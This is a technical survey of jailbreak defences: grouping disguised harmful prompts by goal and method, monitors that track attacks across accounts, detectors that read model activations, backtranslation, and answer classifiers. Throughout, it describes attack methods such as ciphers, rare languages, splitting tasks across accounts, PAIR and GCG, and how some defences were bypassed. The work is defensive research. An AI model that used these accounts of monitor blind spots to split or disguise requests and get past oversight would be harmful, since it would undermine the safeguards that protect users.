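Plainly worded requests may not need this step. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) embedded undisguised harmful prompts directly and grouped them with k-means. It set the number of clusters to 14 to match the 14 types of cyberattack it had already defined, and the results broadly supported those types.

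The instructions given to the describing model matter when prompts are disguised. *SAID* (2025), a defence against jailbreaks, has the target model state the user's core goal in one sentence and ignore background stories, examples and formatting tricks. It divides long prompts into segments and describes each one separately, so the model is less likely to miss a short request inside a long template.

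The model describing the prompt also has to understand it. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) disguised 105 harmful requests in several ways and measured how often six models both identified the harmful request and treated it as the request to answer. A refusal counted if it showed that the model had identified the request it was refusing.

| Model | Plain English | Caesar cipher | Zulu | Yoruba | Formal logic |
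|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 96.2% | 50.5% | 41.0% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.1% | blocked | 87.6% | 85.7% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.1% | blocked | 92.4% | 93.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 97.1% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100.0% | 68.6% | 86.7% | 72.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100.0% | 99.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% | 96.2% |

For the Caesar cipher, every output from the two Claude models was blocked or empty. For formal logic, 40% of Sonnet's outputs and 57% of Opus's were also blocked or empty, which accounts for nearly all of their failures there. A provider would need to turn off the filters that protect ordinary users when it runs its describing model, or the most suspicious prompts might get no description.

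These figures probably understate how well the models could describe prompts. Jiang and colleagues studied the models' answers, so they counted a model that only translated the request as a failure, but a translation would be enough for grouping.

Some disguises also remove information, and if a translated prompt is vague, even a perfect translator can't tell exactly what the writer wanted. The hardest disguise in the study was Toki Pona, an invented language with a very small vocabulary. The models recovered between 15% and 72% of the requests written in it. Jiang and colleagues then translated the Toki Pona prompts into three increasingly explicit English versions. Recovery was 15 to 41 percentage points higher with the most explicit version than with the least explicit.

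When both prompts in a pair are disguised, the model has to understand both to match them reliably. If its errors are independent, a model that understands 50.5% of Zulu requests will describe both prompts correctly about 26% of the time (0.505²). A model that understands 99% will get both right about 98% of the time. Matching a Zulu prompt to a plain English one is easier, because the model is unlikely to misunderstand the English prompt.

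A model that doesn't understand a prompt may still accurately describe its form, such as "The user sent an encoded message". All the enciphered prompts it didn't understand would then form one cluster, as they might with ordinary embeddings.

A prompt can mislead the model that describes it, even when the model understands the words. If someone falsely claims to own a bicycle, the description will probably repeat the claim. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine a user's true intentions. A description of one small piece of a task also can't reveal the whole task, so the provider has to look at several pieces together.

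### Clustering requests as they arrive

Clio analyses past conversations, and rerunning it for every new request would be too slow to stop an attack in progress. Brown and colleagues' monitor instead updates its clusters with each request. They designed it for attacks in which one model divides a hacking task among agents in separate accounts, so that each agent's work looks like ordinary programming.

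A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads one conversation at a time, first gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. An embedding model then computes an embedding e of the conversation so far, and the system finds the cluster whose centre c is most similar:

j* = arg maxⱼ (e · cⱼ)

If the best match falls below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins cluster j* and shifts that cluster's centre slightly. If a million earlier conversations form 10,000 clusters, each new request needs 10,000 comparisons with cluster centres instead of a million with individual conversations.

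Each cluster keeps its suspicious conversations, without exact duplicates, ranked by score. A second monitor, also a language model, runs if the new request is fairly suspicious by itself or if the cluster has enough evidence from other accounts. The evidence is enough when several of the cluster's conversations score above a minimum and its highest scores add up to more than a set total. The second monitor reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to allow the new request.

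Suppose a standard monitor blocks only requests that score at least 0.8, and a second monitor reviews any cluster whose five highest scores total more than 2. Five requests in one cluster, each from a different account and each scoring 0.45, would all get past the standard monitor. Their scores total 2.25, so the second monitor would review them.

This system embeds the conversations themselves, whereas Clio embeds descriptions of their goals. Its clusters therefore group similar content, and the second monitor checks whether the conversations share a harmful goal. Embeddings have problems with ciphers and rare languages, so the system may put such requests in the wrong cluster, and the second monitor would then not compare them with related ones. Having a model describe each request first might help, but would add a model call and a delay.

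### Campaigns caught and harmless users refused

Brown and colleagues hid the conversations from 50 distributed attacks among harmless coding and web-browsing conversations. They repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

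| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

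With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, clustering caught about 11 percentage points more of the campaigns at the same false-positive rate. It caught 85% of campaigns with less than half as many false alarms as the standard monitor. The system added little delay for about 99% of requests, because the second monitor rarely had to read anything.

A false-positive rate of 1.47% still affects many people. Out of 27,200 harmless conversations, about 400 would include a refusal (0.0147 × 27,200). Even if the monitor also flagged all 272 harmful conversations, about 60% of the 672 flagged conversations would be harmless. Catching 85% of campaigns would require refusing something in about 1,170 harmless conversations with clustering, or about 2,450 with the standard monitor.

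Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 101. If one in 10,000 were harmful and the false-positive rate stayed at 1.47%, a million conversations would include 100 harmful ones and about 14,700 false alarms. A provider might accept that many false alarms when choosing which conversations to examine further, but probably not when refusing requests.

The rate could also be higher for security professionals. The harmless test conversations were mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, while the policy forbade hacking exercises that many honest people do for practice. Brown and colleagues say they chose this policy for the experiment and don't recommend it for real use.

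### Jailbreaks from several accounts

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user identities. Some used ordinary jailbreaks, which the monitor wasn't designed to catch, such as presenting a harmful request as code review or debugging.

The monitor caught many of them anyway, because the testers reused variants of their jailbreaks after changing accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related text built up in other sessions. Extra text within one conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens.

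Variants from different accounts are useful evidence because an attacker developing a jailbreak has to try repeatedly. PAIR does this automatically, and its successful prompts for one goal have similar embeddings. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that judging similar queries together cut PAIR's success rate from 80% to 9%, but that attackers who adapted to the grouping got past it.

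Six people working on a limited set of hacking exercises would produce many related requests. If someone tries a jailbreak once and leaves, the monitor has nothing to connect that attempt to unless others send something similar. A finished jailbreak may also need only one attempt, so grouping across accounts works better while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak that works.

### Training an encoder to recognise a shared goal

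Ordinary embeddings have trouble grouping the pieces of a split task because the pieces can be about different subjects. "Which glue sticks to rubber?" and "How do I lever a tyre off a rim?" could both come from someone repairing a puncture, but neither question mentions one, and they share no important words.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained an encoder, another name for an embedding model, to place such pieces close together when they serve the same harmful goal. They assumed that the provider knows nothing about who sent a request, so the system has to rely on the text alone. For each harmful piece i, training minimises this quantity:

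Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ)]

Here z is an embedding, P is the set of other texts in the batch with the same goal, and j runs over every other text in the batch. The formula resembles the one for LaBSE, with pieces of one goal in place of translations. The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. If a piece has similarity 0.8 to a related piece and 0.6 to an unrelated one, the fraction in brackets is 0.55 when τ is 1 but 0.88 when τ is 0.1.

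The training pulls only harmful texts together. It pushes harmless texts and harmful ones apart, but doesn't pull harmless texts together even when they share a goal. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that treated harmful and harmless goals alike, and it performed far worse. They included the complete harmful request in training along with its pieces, so two pieces with little in common can both move towards the complete request, and therefore towards each other.

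A second encoder, which keeps its original training, looks for near-repeats. A new request that closely matches an earlier one gets the same decision. Otherwise, the system blocks the request if the specially trained encoder finds any earlier request that is similar enough. The first piece of a task usually gets through because the system has nothing to compare it with. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

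Sun and colleagues built a collection of 3.62 million requests, including pieces of 8,681 harmful goals and 250,625 harmless ones. They tested TwinGate on goals it hadn't seen in training. It blocked at least one piece for more than 76% of harmful goals, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false-positive rate above 10%, nearly 100 times TwinGate's at the same recall.

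TwinGate's 0.2% false-alarm rate isn't directly comparable with the 1.47% that Brown and colleagues report, because it counts single requests instead of whole conversations. If errors are independent, someone who sends 20 harmless requests has about a 4% chance of triggering at least one false alarm at TwinGate's rate. The two studies also used different attacks and different harmless traffic.

When Sun and colleagues replaced the specially trained encoder with a larger general-purpose one, performance dropped sharply. This is the clearest evidence that ordinary embeddings measure similarity of subject, and that a provider has to train a model to recognise a shared goal when the subjects differ. The trained encoder performed only slightly worse on pieces written by a model whose output it had never seen.

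In a live test, an attacker that split its requests into pieces succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% with TwinGate. Its success against TwinGate rose to only 16% when another model reworded every piece, and to 18% when the attacker added suffixes optimised against the encoder. These results suggest that grouping by goal can withstand some rewording and optimised suffixes. Sun and colleagues didn't test translations or ciphers, which would require an encoder that can read them.

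TwinGate is also fast. Its two encoders have about 400 million parameters, and it handled more than 1,700 requests per second on four processors, compared with about 200 for the larger guard models. However, it doesn't write descriptions, so a reviewer would have to read the matching requests to identify their shared goal.

### What goal-based groups hide

The main drawback of grouping by goal is that each group can mix methods, so a provider learns what people want but not which weakness to fix. Suppose 100 jailbreaks ask for the same thing, 60 through role play, 30 through translation and 10 through a cipher. Grouping them together is perfect by goal, but only 2,250 of the 4,950 pairs share a method, so the group's precision by method is 45%. Training the model to resist the role play would not address the other 40 prompts.

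The opposite problem, separating prompts that share a technique, is harder to notice. If people use a new cipher for 50 different goals, grouping by goal could put one encoded prompt in each of 50 clusters. Each cluster would look familiar, and no reviewer would see all 50 prompts together. A provider trying to block a technique that works on many tasks would be better off grouping the prompts without decoding them, since that might keep them in one cluster.

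Embedding the original prompts doesn't reliably identify the attack method either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, clustered attack templates from several test collections. Templates that used the same set of techniques shared a cluster in 98% of cases within one collection but only 0.3% across collections, compared with 15% for random pairs. The clusters mostly reflected each collection's wording, so they would be a poor guide to whether two unrelated attackers were using the same technique.

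A better option is to describe the goal and the method separately. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the question put to the describing model determines which conversations end up close together, and they give the user's prompting style as one thing to ask about. In the table of bicycle and bread prompts, asking about style would put the two role-play prompts in one group. The provider has to ask about method while it still has the original prompt, because a description of the goal leaves out the role play, cipher or language.

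*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) shows how different grouping by request can be from grouping by tactic. It clustered the requests and tactics from successful attacks on a Llama model separately, and found 14 clusters of requests and nine families of tactics. Separating them was easier than it would be for a provider, because the paper's system had built each attack from a known request and known tactics, whereas a provider receives only the finished prompt.

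With both descriptions, a provider could arrange flagged prompts in a grid, with a row for each goal and a column for each method. A column with entries in many rows would point to a weakness that attackers can use for many goals. If one row had entries in many columns, that would suggest people are trying hard to get one particular answer. Nobody appears to have tested this on a mixture of rewritten, translated, encoded and suffix attacks.

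Goal-based groups can also help a provider find new methods. If a strange string decodes to a request that already has a cluster, reviewers know what the sender wanted and can focus on the encoding. They can then pick one example of each method from the cluster and generate variants for training a classifier, as in *Rapid Response*.

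## Grouping by the model's internal activity and its output

For every jailbreak attempt, a provider that runs the target model has the prompt, the activations the model computes while reading it, and the answer the model writes. Prompts that share no words might still produce similar activations if they use the same method, or similar answers if they have the same goal.

Derya and Sunar's fingerprint and OMNIGUARD already use activations, but only to detect attacks, not to sort them into families.

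### Testing whether an attack method is new

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether any known method could have produced a run of incoming attacks. Their detector needs reference prompts from each known method. It reduces the target model's activations for a prompt to at most 32 numbers, then uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual the prompt is for each method. A p-value compares the new prompt with the reference prompts:

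pₖ(x) = (1 + number of reference prompts at least as unusual as x) / (nₖ + 1)

Here x is the new prompt, k is a known method and nₖ is the number of reference prompts for that method. If 4 of the 99 reference prompts are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. A small p-value is evidence that the prompt doesn't come from method k.

One small p-value could be chance, because about 5% of prompts that do come from the method will score 0.05 or less. One of the detectors therefore averages the evidence over the last ten prompts:

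Cₖ = −(1/10) Σ log pₖ(xₜ)

When the prompts come from method k, their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Cₖ is about 1 on average. If ten prompts each have a p-value of 0.05, Cₖ is 3.0. The detector calculates Cₖ for every known method and raises an alarm if the lowest value stays above a threshold, about 2.56 in the main test, for three prompts in a row.

Keeping the lowest value prevents most false alarms when an attacker switches between known methods. After a switch from PAIR to GCG, for example, the new prompts look very unusual for PAIR but normal for GCG, so the lowest value soon returns to about 1.

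Qian and colleagues also tested detectors that accumulate evidence over the whole stream instead of just the most recent prompts. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and eleven attack methods, including PAIR, TAP, GCG, human-written jailbreaks and undisguised requests. They held out each method in turn and treated the others as known. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts, and any switch of method came halfway through.

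| Detector | Switches to an unseen method recognised | Alarms after a switch between known methods | False alarms in single-method streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent prompts only | 45.8% | 0.6% | 0 of 1,835 |
| Whole stream | 64.8% | 0.3% | 0 of 1,835 |
| Whole stream, less cautious | 72.0% | 0% | 8 of 1,835 |

The results varied a lot between methods, and there were only eleven methods, so the 95% interval for the 64.8% average runs from 49% to 79%.

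Nearly all of this variation follows from how far the unseen method is from the nearest known one. For the detector that uses recent prompts, the correlation between that distance and the detection rate was 0.98. TAP extends PAIR, for instance, so a provider that already has PAIR on its list might get no alarm when TAP appears.

A missed alarm of this kind matters less for grouping prompts than for discovering new methods. If TAP prompts produce internal activity similar to that of PAIR prompts, a provider could reasonably group them with PAIR and test whether the same fix works. The provider could also sort prompts by assigning each one to the method with the highest p-value and setting aside those with low p-values for every method. Qian and colleagues didn't test this, and the prompts set aside could be a mix from several unseen methods.

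### Mixed traffic

The test assumes that the stream contains only attacks, from one method at a time. A provider would need a classifier to pick out the attacks first, and any harmless prompts it flagged by mistake might look like a new method.

Real traffic also mixes prompts from many attackers. When Qian and colleagues switched between known methods every five prompts, the detector that uses recent prompts raised false alarms in 61% of streams, compared with 2.7% when they switched every 40 prompts. When an unseen method appeared in short bursts between stretches of a known one, the detector caught 45% of bursts that lasted 12 prompts, but only 8% of those that lasted three.

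A provider could reduce the mixing by running the test on one account or one cluster at a time. The detector bases each decision on 12 prompts, so this could work against an attacker who runs PAIR, which sends up to 90 prompts per request, but not against someone who pastes in a single jailbreak.

Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks to see how much an alarm would add to two existing detectors. On their own, the detectors caught 40% and 30% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Stopping every prompt after an alarm raised these figures by 7 to 10 percentage points. The replay contained no harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how many ordinary users such a policy would affect.

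The eleven methods didn't include translation into rare languages or ciphers such as Base64. Derya and Sunar found that Zulu and Base64 prompts produce very unusual activity inside a model, which suggests that these methods would be easy to recognise as new.

### Traces of different jailbreak types

If each method leaves its own trace inside the model, a provider could cluster the activations without a list of known methods. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for such traces in four open models using 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each request, they subtracted the activations for the plain version from those for the jailbreak version:

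Δa = a(jailbreak) − a(plain request)

The activations came from a middle layer at the last token of the prompt. In a plot of the differences for the most effective jailbreaks, prompts of the same type formed clear clusters. In the two Vicuna models, related types, such as those that ask for a particular writing style and those that invent an evil character, also lay near each other.

Most of these clusters aren't surprising. The prompts in each one share a template, so word matching would group them too. The exception is GCG. Ball and colleagues used a different gibberish suffix for each request, but the prompts still formed a cluster. This is good evidence that activations can group suffix attacks that share no wording.

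Subtracting the plain version's activations removes much of the information about the goal, which makes the task easier than it would be for a provider, who has only the disguised prompt. Without the plain version, prompts might cluster by goal instead. A provider could have a model describe the goal, run that description through the target model as a plain request, and subtract the resulting activations, but nobody appears to have tested this.

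Ball and colleagues also averaged the differences for each type to get one "jailbreak vector" per type. Most pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, so the types have a good deal in common. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part s and a part o that belongs to one type only. If all these parts are at right angles and the individual parts have equal length, the similarity of two types is:

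cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖o‖²)

A similarity of 0.5 then means the shared part makes up half of each vector's squared length. Subtracting the average of the vectors would remove most of the shared part and make the types easier to tell apart.

The shared part is useful for blocking attacks. Ball and colleagues took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations as it answered. On average, at most 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, including those of other types, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector. The GCG vector stopped every jailbreak tested on the three models where they tried it. One fix can therefore cover several methods, so a provider doesn't always have to separate them first.

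One possible explanation is that jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Ball and colleagues found a weaker signal for successful jailbreaks in most of the models, but the types that weakened it most were not the ones that worked most often. They left out Base64, ROT13 and multi-message attacks, and tested only English and Italian, so their clusters don't show how prompts in ciphers or rare languages would group.

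Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produce different patterns of internal activity in several kinds of model. In a Llama model without its safety training, they skipped the layers where jailbreaks stood out most. This blocked 78% of the jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Their classifier labels prompts only as jailbreak or harmless, so it doesn't distinguish one jailbreak method from another.

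### Separating goal from framing

A model's activations contain information about both a prompt's goal and its method, and a clustering algorithm may group prompts by whichever is stronger. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, trained a small network to separate the goal from the framing, their term for how a prompt presents its goal. Framing covers methods such as role play, but not ciphers or suffixes.

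The collection began with jailbreaks written by PAIR and a set of harmless prompts. GPT-4.1 rewrote these, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other the same. For example, changing the goal would have a retired mechanic explain bread instead of tyres, while changing the framing would have a safety inspector ask about tyres. With plain versions added, the collection has 6,269 prompts.

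The network takes the target model's activations as input and produces two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training makes the goal lists more similar when two prompts share a goal, and the framing lists more similar when they share a framing. It also penalises overlap between the two lists and requires that a second network can reconstruct the original activations from them.

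Farzam and colleagues measured the separation with η², the share of the variation in a set of numbers that lies between groups and not within them:

η² = variation between group averages / total variation

Suppose two tyre prompts have the values 1 and 3, and two bread prompts have the values 5 and 7. The squared distances from the overall average of 4 add up to 20. If each value were replaced by its group's average, 2 or 6, the sum would be 16. So η² is 16/20, or 0.8, which means the goal explains 80% of the variation.

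| Target model | Goal list, explained by goal | Goal list, explained by framing | Framing list, explained by framing | Framing list, explained by goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The separation is only partial. In most of these models, the goal list follows the goal about two to three times as strongly as it follows the framing, but in Llama-3 the framing list follows the framing only slightly more than the goal. Clusters based on the framing list would therefore still split or merge some methods according to what people asked for. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allowed some overlap, because not every framing makes sense with every goal.

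A detector built from the framing list flags prompts whose framing is unlike that of about 1,200 harmless ones. It classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly across eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield. The detector doesn't group the prompts it flags.

A provider could try clustering the two lists separately to fill in the previous section's grid of goals and methods without asking a model to describe anything. In Llama-2, the goal and the framing were clearest at different layers, so reading each list from its own layer might work better. But a network trained on readable English rewrites has learned nothing about ciphers or rare languages, so it might put the encoding or the language of those prompts in either list.

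### Similar answers to different prompts

A jailbreak can disguise a request in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain roughly the same information each time. For example, the model might answer the prompt about the retired mechanic's evening class with "Remove the wheel, lever the tyre off the rim, find the hole, patch it and pump the tyre up". It might tell the safety inspector with a punctured inner tube, "Take the wheel off, lever the tyre off the rim, find the hole, patch it and refit the tyre".

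These answers share 10 of their 24 distinct three-word sequences, so their Jaccard index is 0.42, compared with 0 for the prompts. Real answers are longer and would vary more in wording, but their embeddings should be close because they describe the same repair. This also applies when the prompt is in Swahili or a cipher, as long as the answer is in plain English or the provider can translate it.

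Part of the disguise can carry over into the answer. For example, a model asked for a film script writes its answer as one, and PAIR often supplies the answer's opening words. If many attackers ask for the same format, their answers could cluster by format instead of goal.

Disguises can also make answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 got 74% of the difficult science questions in a test right without a jailbreak, but 32% and 49% with two jailbreaks that disguised both the request and the answer. A wrong answer about tyres is still about tyres, so errors should make it harder to match answers by their exact steps than by their subject.

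### Working back from the answer to the request

A provider can remove much of an answer's format by asking a model what request the answer responds to. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to block jailbreaks. The target model first answers the prompt. A second model receives only the answer and infers the request behind it. The target model then receives the inferred request, and if it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too.

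For either bicycle answer, the guess might be "How do I repair a punctured tyre?" It leaves out the mechanic and the inspector because neither appears in the answer. The defence relies on the target model being able to refuse a harmful request once the disguise is removed.

Wang and colleagues tested the defence on 50 harmful requests. Each cell shows the attack success rate without the defence and then with it.

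| Attack | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 92% → 2% |
| AutoDAN | 36% → 2% | 60% → 2% | 96% → 4% |
| PAIR, run without the defence | 64% → 12% | 36% → 2% | 92% → 6% |
| PAIR, run against the defence | 64% → 24% | 36% → 6% | 92% → 44% |

A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 10, and an attack counted as successful only if its answer got a 10. Some attacks counted as failures may therefore have produced partly harmful answers.

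When the PAIR attack could adapt to each defence on Vicuna, it succeeded on 96% of requests against a defence that rewords the prompt, but on 44% against backtranslation, which guesses the request from the model's answer. This is the most useful comparison for grouping because rewording a disguised prompt tends to keep the disguise, whereas the answer often reveals the goal.

Wang and colleagues didn't group the guessed requests, but a provider could group them with the methods used for ordinary prompts. The guesses are likely to be short, similarly worded and mostly free of suffixes and role play. Backtranslation also keeps the describing model from seeing the disguise, which might mislead it.

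The inferred request loses some of the original's detail. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the original request was about stealing from a charity. PAIR turned it into a story about a robbery, and the second model inferred a request about stealing from a valuable target. That was enough to trigger a refusal, but it would group the prompt with thefts in general rather than with other attempts to rob charities.

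The second model can also guess wrong. Wang and colleagues check each guess by calculating how likely the target model would be to write the opening of the actual answer in response to it:

l = (1/N) Σ log P(oᵢ | guessed request, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens checked and oᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. The system ignores the guess if l is below −2, which means a perplexity above e², or about 7.4. Without this check, the average quality of Vicuna's answers to harmless questions fell from 6.80 to 6.11 out of 10, mostly because of wrong guesses. With it, quality fell only to 6.34. A provider that groups guesses could use the same check to leave a prompt ungrouped rather than put it in the wrong family.

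It should also change the second model's instructions to ask for the most likely request. Wang and colleagues tell that model to choose the most harmful request if several are possible, which makes sense for blocking but would pull harmless conversations into harmful clusters when grouping.

### Classifiers that read answers

Other safeguards check the answer for harm without guessing the request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and restricted subjects, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They varied the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, so the training data contained the same content in many forms.

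The answer classifier gives a new score after every token and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. With both classifiers, Claude refused more than 95% of jailbreaks that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% with neither classifier. The classifiers increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

Testers also spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, which refused far more harmless requests. None found a jailbreak that got all ten test questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that one universal jailbreak was found in a bug bounty programme.

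The researchers' scoring method could also help with grouping. For each test question, a model listed points that a harmful answer would probably contain, and a grader counted how many appeared. One French answer scored 6 out of 12 on an English list. A provider could use such lists to recognise answers with the same goal in different languages, but only for goals it already knows about.

In the older design, some answers looked harmless unless one also read the prompt, a weakness that matters for grouping too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the conversation before it. Later versions reduce computation by sending only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. The final version uses a probe for the first check. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the target model's activations as it writes.

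| System | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

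A weakness counted as serious if it got more than five of eight test questions answered in at least half the usual detail. The counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. At the rate for separate classifiers, testers would expect about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The cost savings are much clearer.

The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Activations therefore seem to contain information that a text classifier misses. The same combination might help with grouping, but the researchers studied only detection.

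These classifiers can detect that an answer is harmful, but not which other answers it resembles. However, the score after each token shows roughly where an answer became harmful, so a provider could compare the passages around those points and ignore the story or script they appear in.

### Refused and interrupted attempts

Grouping by output works only when there is an answer to compare. If only the last of 24 PAIR attempts gets a harmful answer, comparing harmful answers links none of the 276 possible pairs of attempts. Wang and colleagues' system doesn't guess a request when the target model's first answer is a refusal.

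Refusals are a poor basis for grouping because models often refuse in similar words whatever the subject. Comparing them would put unrelated attacks in one huge cluster. A refusal that names the subject would be more useful, but some providers may prefer not to give attackers that information. Wang and colleagues always return the same refusal for this reason.

Better safeguards make this problem worse, because a classifier that stops an answer early leaves only a fragment, and one that blocks the prompt leaves no answer. The provider could have a model without refusal training complete the answer in private, as Anthropic does to generate training data for its classifiers. But it would then be producing and storing harmful text just to group prompts, which is hard to justify when a short description of the prompt might be enough.

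Activations don't have this limitation, since the model computes them for every prompt, whether or not it refuses. They are therefore better suited to grouping the failed attempts that come before a successful jailbreak.

### Encoded answers

Attackers who encode a request often ask for the answer in the same form. A program can decode a Base64 answer without the prompt, but it needs the key from the prompt to decode an answer in an invented cipher. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their second model might not be able to handle ciphers.

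Coded language is harder to notice because the answer still reads as ordinary text. If a prompt and its answer discuss tyre repair using baking terms, an embedding of the answer will probably place it among bread recipes. The answer would then join the wrong cluster instead of becoming a singleton, so a reviewer would have no reason to look at it again.

Reading the prompt and answer together helps with both problems. A provider could give the whole conversation to a describing model and ask for the real subject of the answer in plain English. But this includes the disguised prompt, which removes part of the advantage of reading the answer alone. The provider could also have the request guessed twice, once from the answer and once from the whole conversation. If the guesses disagree, the prompt might contain coded language.

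### Harmless questions with the same answer

Many harmless questions lead to the same answer as a harmful one. For example, a bicycle's owner and a thief who ask how to open its lock get the same instructions, so grouping by output can't separate them any better than grouping by wording can.

Real attacks are rare, so most of the ordinary traffic that the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses is probably harmless. Many of these harmless requests may be about the same few areas of biology and chemistry as the attacks. The probe was more likely than the text classifier to flag harmless scientific requests.

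The level of detail in the answers can help separate attacks from honest requests. *Constitutional Classifiers*, for instance, permits explanations of school chemistry but restricts instructions for producing dangerous chemicals on a large scale. Few ordinary users need those instructions, so a cluster of such answers is a strong reason to investigate. In computer security, honest professionals often need the same detailed answers as criminals, so a cluster of them is much weaker evidence of an attack.
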